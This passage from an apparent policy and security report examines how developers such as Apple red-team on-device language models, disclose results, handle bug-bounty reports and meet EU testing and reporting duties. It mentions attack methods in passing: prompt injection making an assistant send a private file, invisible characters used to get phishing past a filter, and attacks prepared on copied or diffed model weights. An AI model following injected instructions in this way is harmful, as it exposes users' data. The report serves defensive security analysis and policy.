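Apple also describes a quicker measure for newly discovered risks. While it works on a fix for a later version of the model, it may add related terms to an "overrides list" that triggers special handling. For example, a slur in a prompt might bring up a warning or stop the phone from generating an emoji. Such a list is suited to known words, not to attacks that the sender can rephrase. Apple took about five months to release protections against RSAC's prompt injection attack.

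An update doesn't change a copy of the model that an attacker has already taken. If the developer made the new version by fine-tuning the old one, the attacker can still use that copy to prepare attacks on the new version. The retest should therefore include attacks prepared on the old model and run against the new one. An attacker can also compare the old and new model files to see what the developer changed, then use that information to attack people who haven't updated.

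These delays justify a stricter release threshold for an on-device model than for the same model on a server, where a mistake is easier to correct.

### What developers disclose about their testing

Apple has published less about its red teaming with each generation of its language models. It tested the first, in 2024, with people and automated tools. Each human tester received a category of harm and a type of attack, had a fixed number of turns to get a forbidden answer, and rated the result. Apple also had people grade responses to more than a thousand adversarial prompts, and they found violations in 7.5% of the on-device model's answers. Apple had removed prompts that every version handled safely, so the rate for harmful requests in general was probably lower.

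In a 2025 report, Apple described human red teaming of its features to find risks specific to each region, but didn't mention automated red teaming. It said it had compared its models' safety with that of other companies' models, but gave no results. It also named prompt injection as a risk without giving a success rate. Apple did report that compressing the on-device model from 16 bits per weight to 2 lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4. It published no such comparison for safety, so outsiders can't tell whether compression weakened the model's resistance to attack.

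For the third generation, announced in June 2026, Apple described red teaming in part of one sentence, which mentions human testers and native speakers. Apple reported "significant progress" on responsible AI without giving figures, and promised a technical report later that summer. In late October, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) said that Apple had explained how the larger on-device model was built and what it is for in three sentences.

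Apple may have continued automated testing without mentioning it. But none of these accounts gives a release threshold, says how many attacks succeeded before the fixes, or mentions a feature that Apple delayed or dropped because of a test. Google's description of the safety layers around Gemini Nano leaves out similar information.

Developers have a good reason to keep working attacks private, especially while old phones remain exposed. They could still publish the number of attempts in each family of attack, the success rate before and after hardening, the build they tested, whether the filters were on, and the threshold they had set. An attacker couldn't learn what to type from any of this. If developers published the threshold before testing, outsiders could also check whether they had kept to it.

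### Outside reports and the security boundary

Outsiders find flaws that a developer's own team misses, and some companies pay a bounty for reporting them. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports through its bounty programme. The first described a crash that occurs when a program loads Apple's hand-gesture model. The second concerned internal build codes, which could help someone link releases or recognise an unannounced model. These codes appeared in all 166 of the model bundles that contained a readable description of the network. The third concerned an internal storage address in a model's description. The researchers tried to reach it and found nothing there.

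Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the fault "only crashes your own application process" and crosses no security boundary, meaning it doesn't let anyone do something the system is meant to prevent. An app can already stop itself at any time, so it gains nothing by crashing itself. The researchers agreed, and their evidence supports that view, since the faulty code only reads memory and they found no way for an attacker to learn what it had read.

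The same bug would matter much more if a stranger could trigger it on someone else's phone. One of Apple's background services is designed to load the hand-gesture model when it analyses media, so a video could in principle crash it. The team tried a video containing hands, and the service didn't crash. It also ran without crashing for 13.7 hours on a device updated to iOS 27.0, where loading the model directly still caused the fault. Apple's decision was reasonable on this evidence, but a severity rating should change if someone finds a new way to reach the bug. Developers also have good reason to fix bugs that earn no bounty.

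The researchers chose not to report two other findings, the missing integrity checks on weights and the phishing messages that passed the filter. They considered the phishing result a matter of how well the classifier works. That view is hard to reconcile with the start of their paper, where they call Apple's models "a security boundary in the same sense as a system daemon" (a background service) because the models process untrusted input and other software relies on their output.

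Every classifier makes mistakes, and a company that treated each one as a vulnerability would receive more reports than it could read. But an attacker who can cause a particular mistake at will has some control over the software that relies on the model. Apple released protections after RSAC's report, so it evidently doesn't dismiss all such attacks.

A sensible rule would treat a model error as a security flaw if someone can cause it reliably and the system depends on the model's answer to protect a person or limit what an attacker can do. A face check that accepts a fraudster qualifies, even if the fraudster owns the phone. So does an assistant that sends a private file because of an instruction in an email. The gesture-model crash doesn't qualify on present evidence. Undisguised phishing that passes a filter built to catch advertisements is a quality problem, unless the company tells customers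 that the filter protects them from fraud. Using invisible characters against that filter is a harder case, because the attacker has reliable control but gains little. A bounty programme could accept such reports but pay less for them.

Licence terms may put off some outside testers. Simon notes that Apple's licence prohibits decompiling and reverse engineering its software. Simon therefore studied the new model from the outside, monitoring what the computer read, stored and consumed, and using Apple's public commands to test the model's answers. This approach can reveal bad answers, but it doesn't allow white-box attacks, which require the weights. A developer who wants useful reports should state in writing which tests it allows on its models.

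### Testing duties in the European Union

Two EU laws bear on this work, but neither yet imposes a general duty to test on-device models against attack.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have protections, suited to their circumstances, against attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act's biometric category also excludes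 systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as many face checks do.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". This duty is already in force. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter containing it has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A common estimate of the computation is six operations per weight for each training token. Apple's 2025 on-device model has about 3 billion weights and went through about 14 trillion tokens in its main training run, which gives

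6 × 3×10⁹ × 14×10¹² ≈ 2.5×10²³

or about a fortieth of the threshold. Later training stages add to this, but not nearly enough to reach it. The duty to test therefore falls mainly on much larger models, although a small one is easier for an attacker to copy.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with digital elements, including phones and many apps. Its duty to test products regularly for security starts with most of its other requirements on 11 December 2027, the date that Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) also gives for conformity assessments of new products. Only the reporting rules apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines for an exploited vulnerability:

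- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available

A fix can be available long before most phones have it, so the final report may be due while many customers are still exposed.

The rules also cover products that were on sale before the rules took effect, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but their duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old phone's model without having to fix the vulnerability.

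A developer doesn't have to report a successful attack from its own tests. Freshfields explains that active exploitation requires reliable evidence of a malicious actor, and TechTarget notes that flaws patched before anyone exploits them are exempt. Deciding which model errors count as vulnerabilities is harder. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so an error that lets scammers reliably get past a fraud filter may qualify even if the company's bounty programme would reject it. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, so a developer should decide who will make that judgement before the first complaint arrives.
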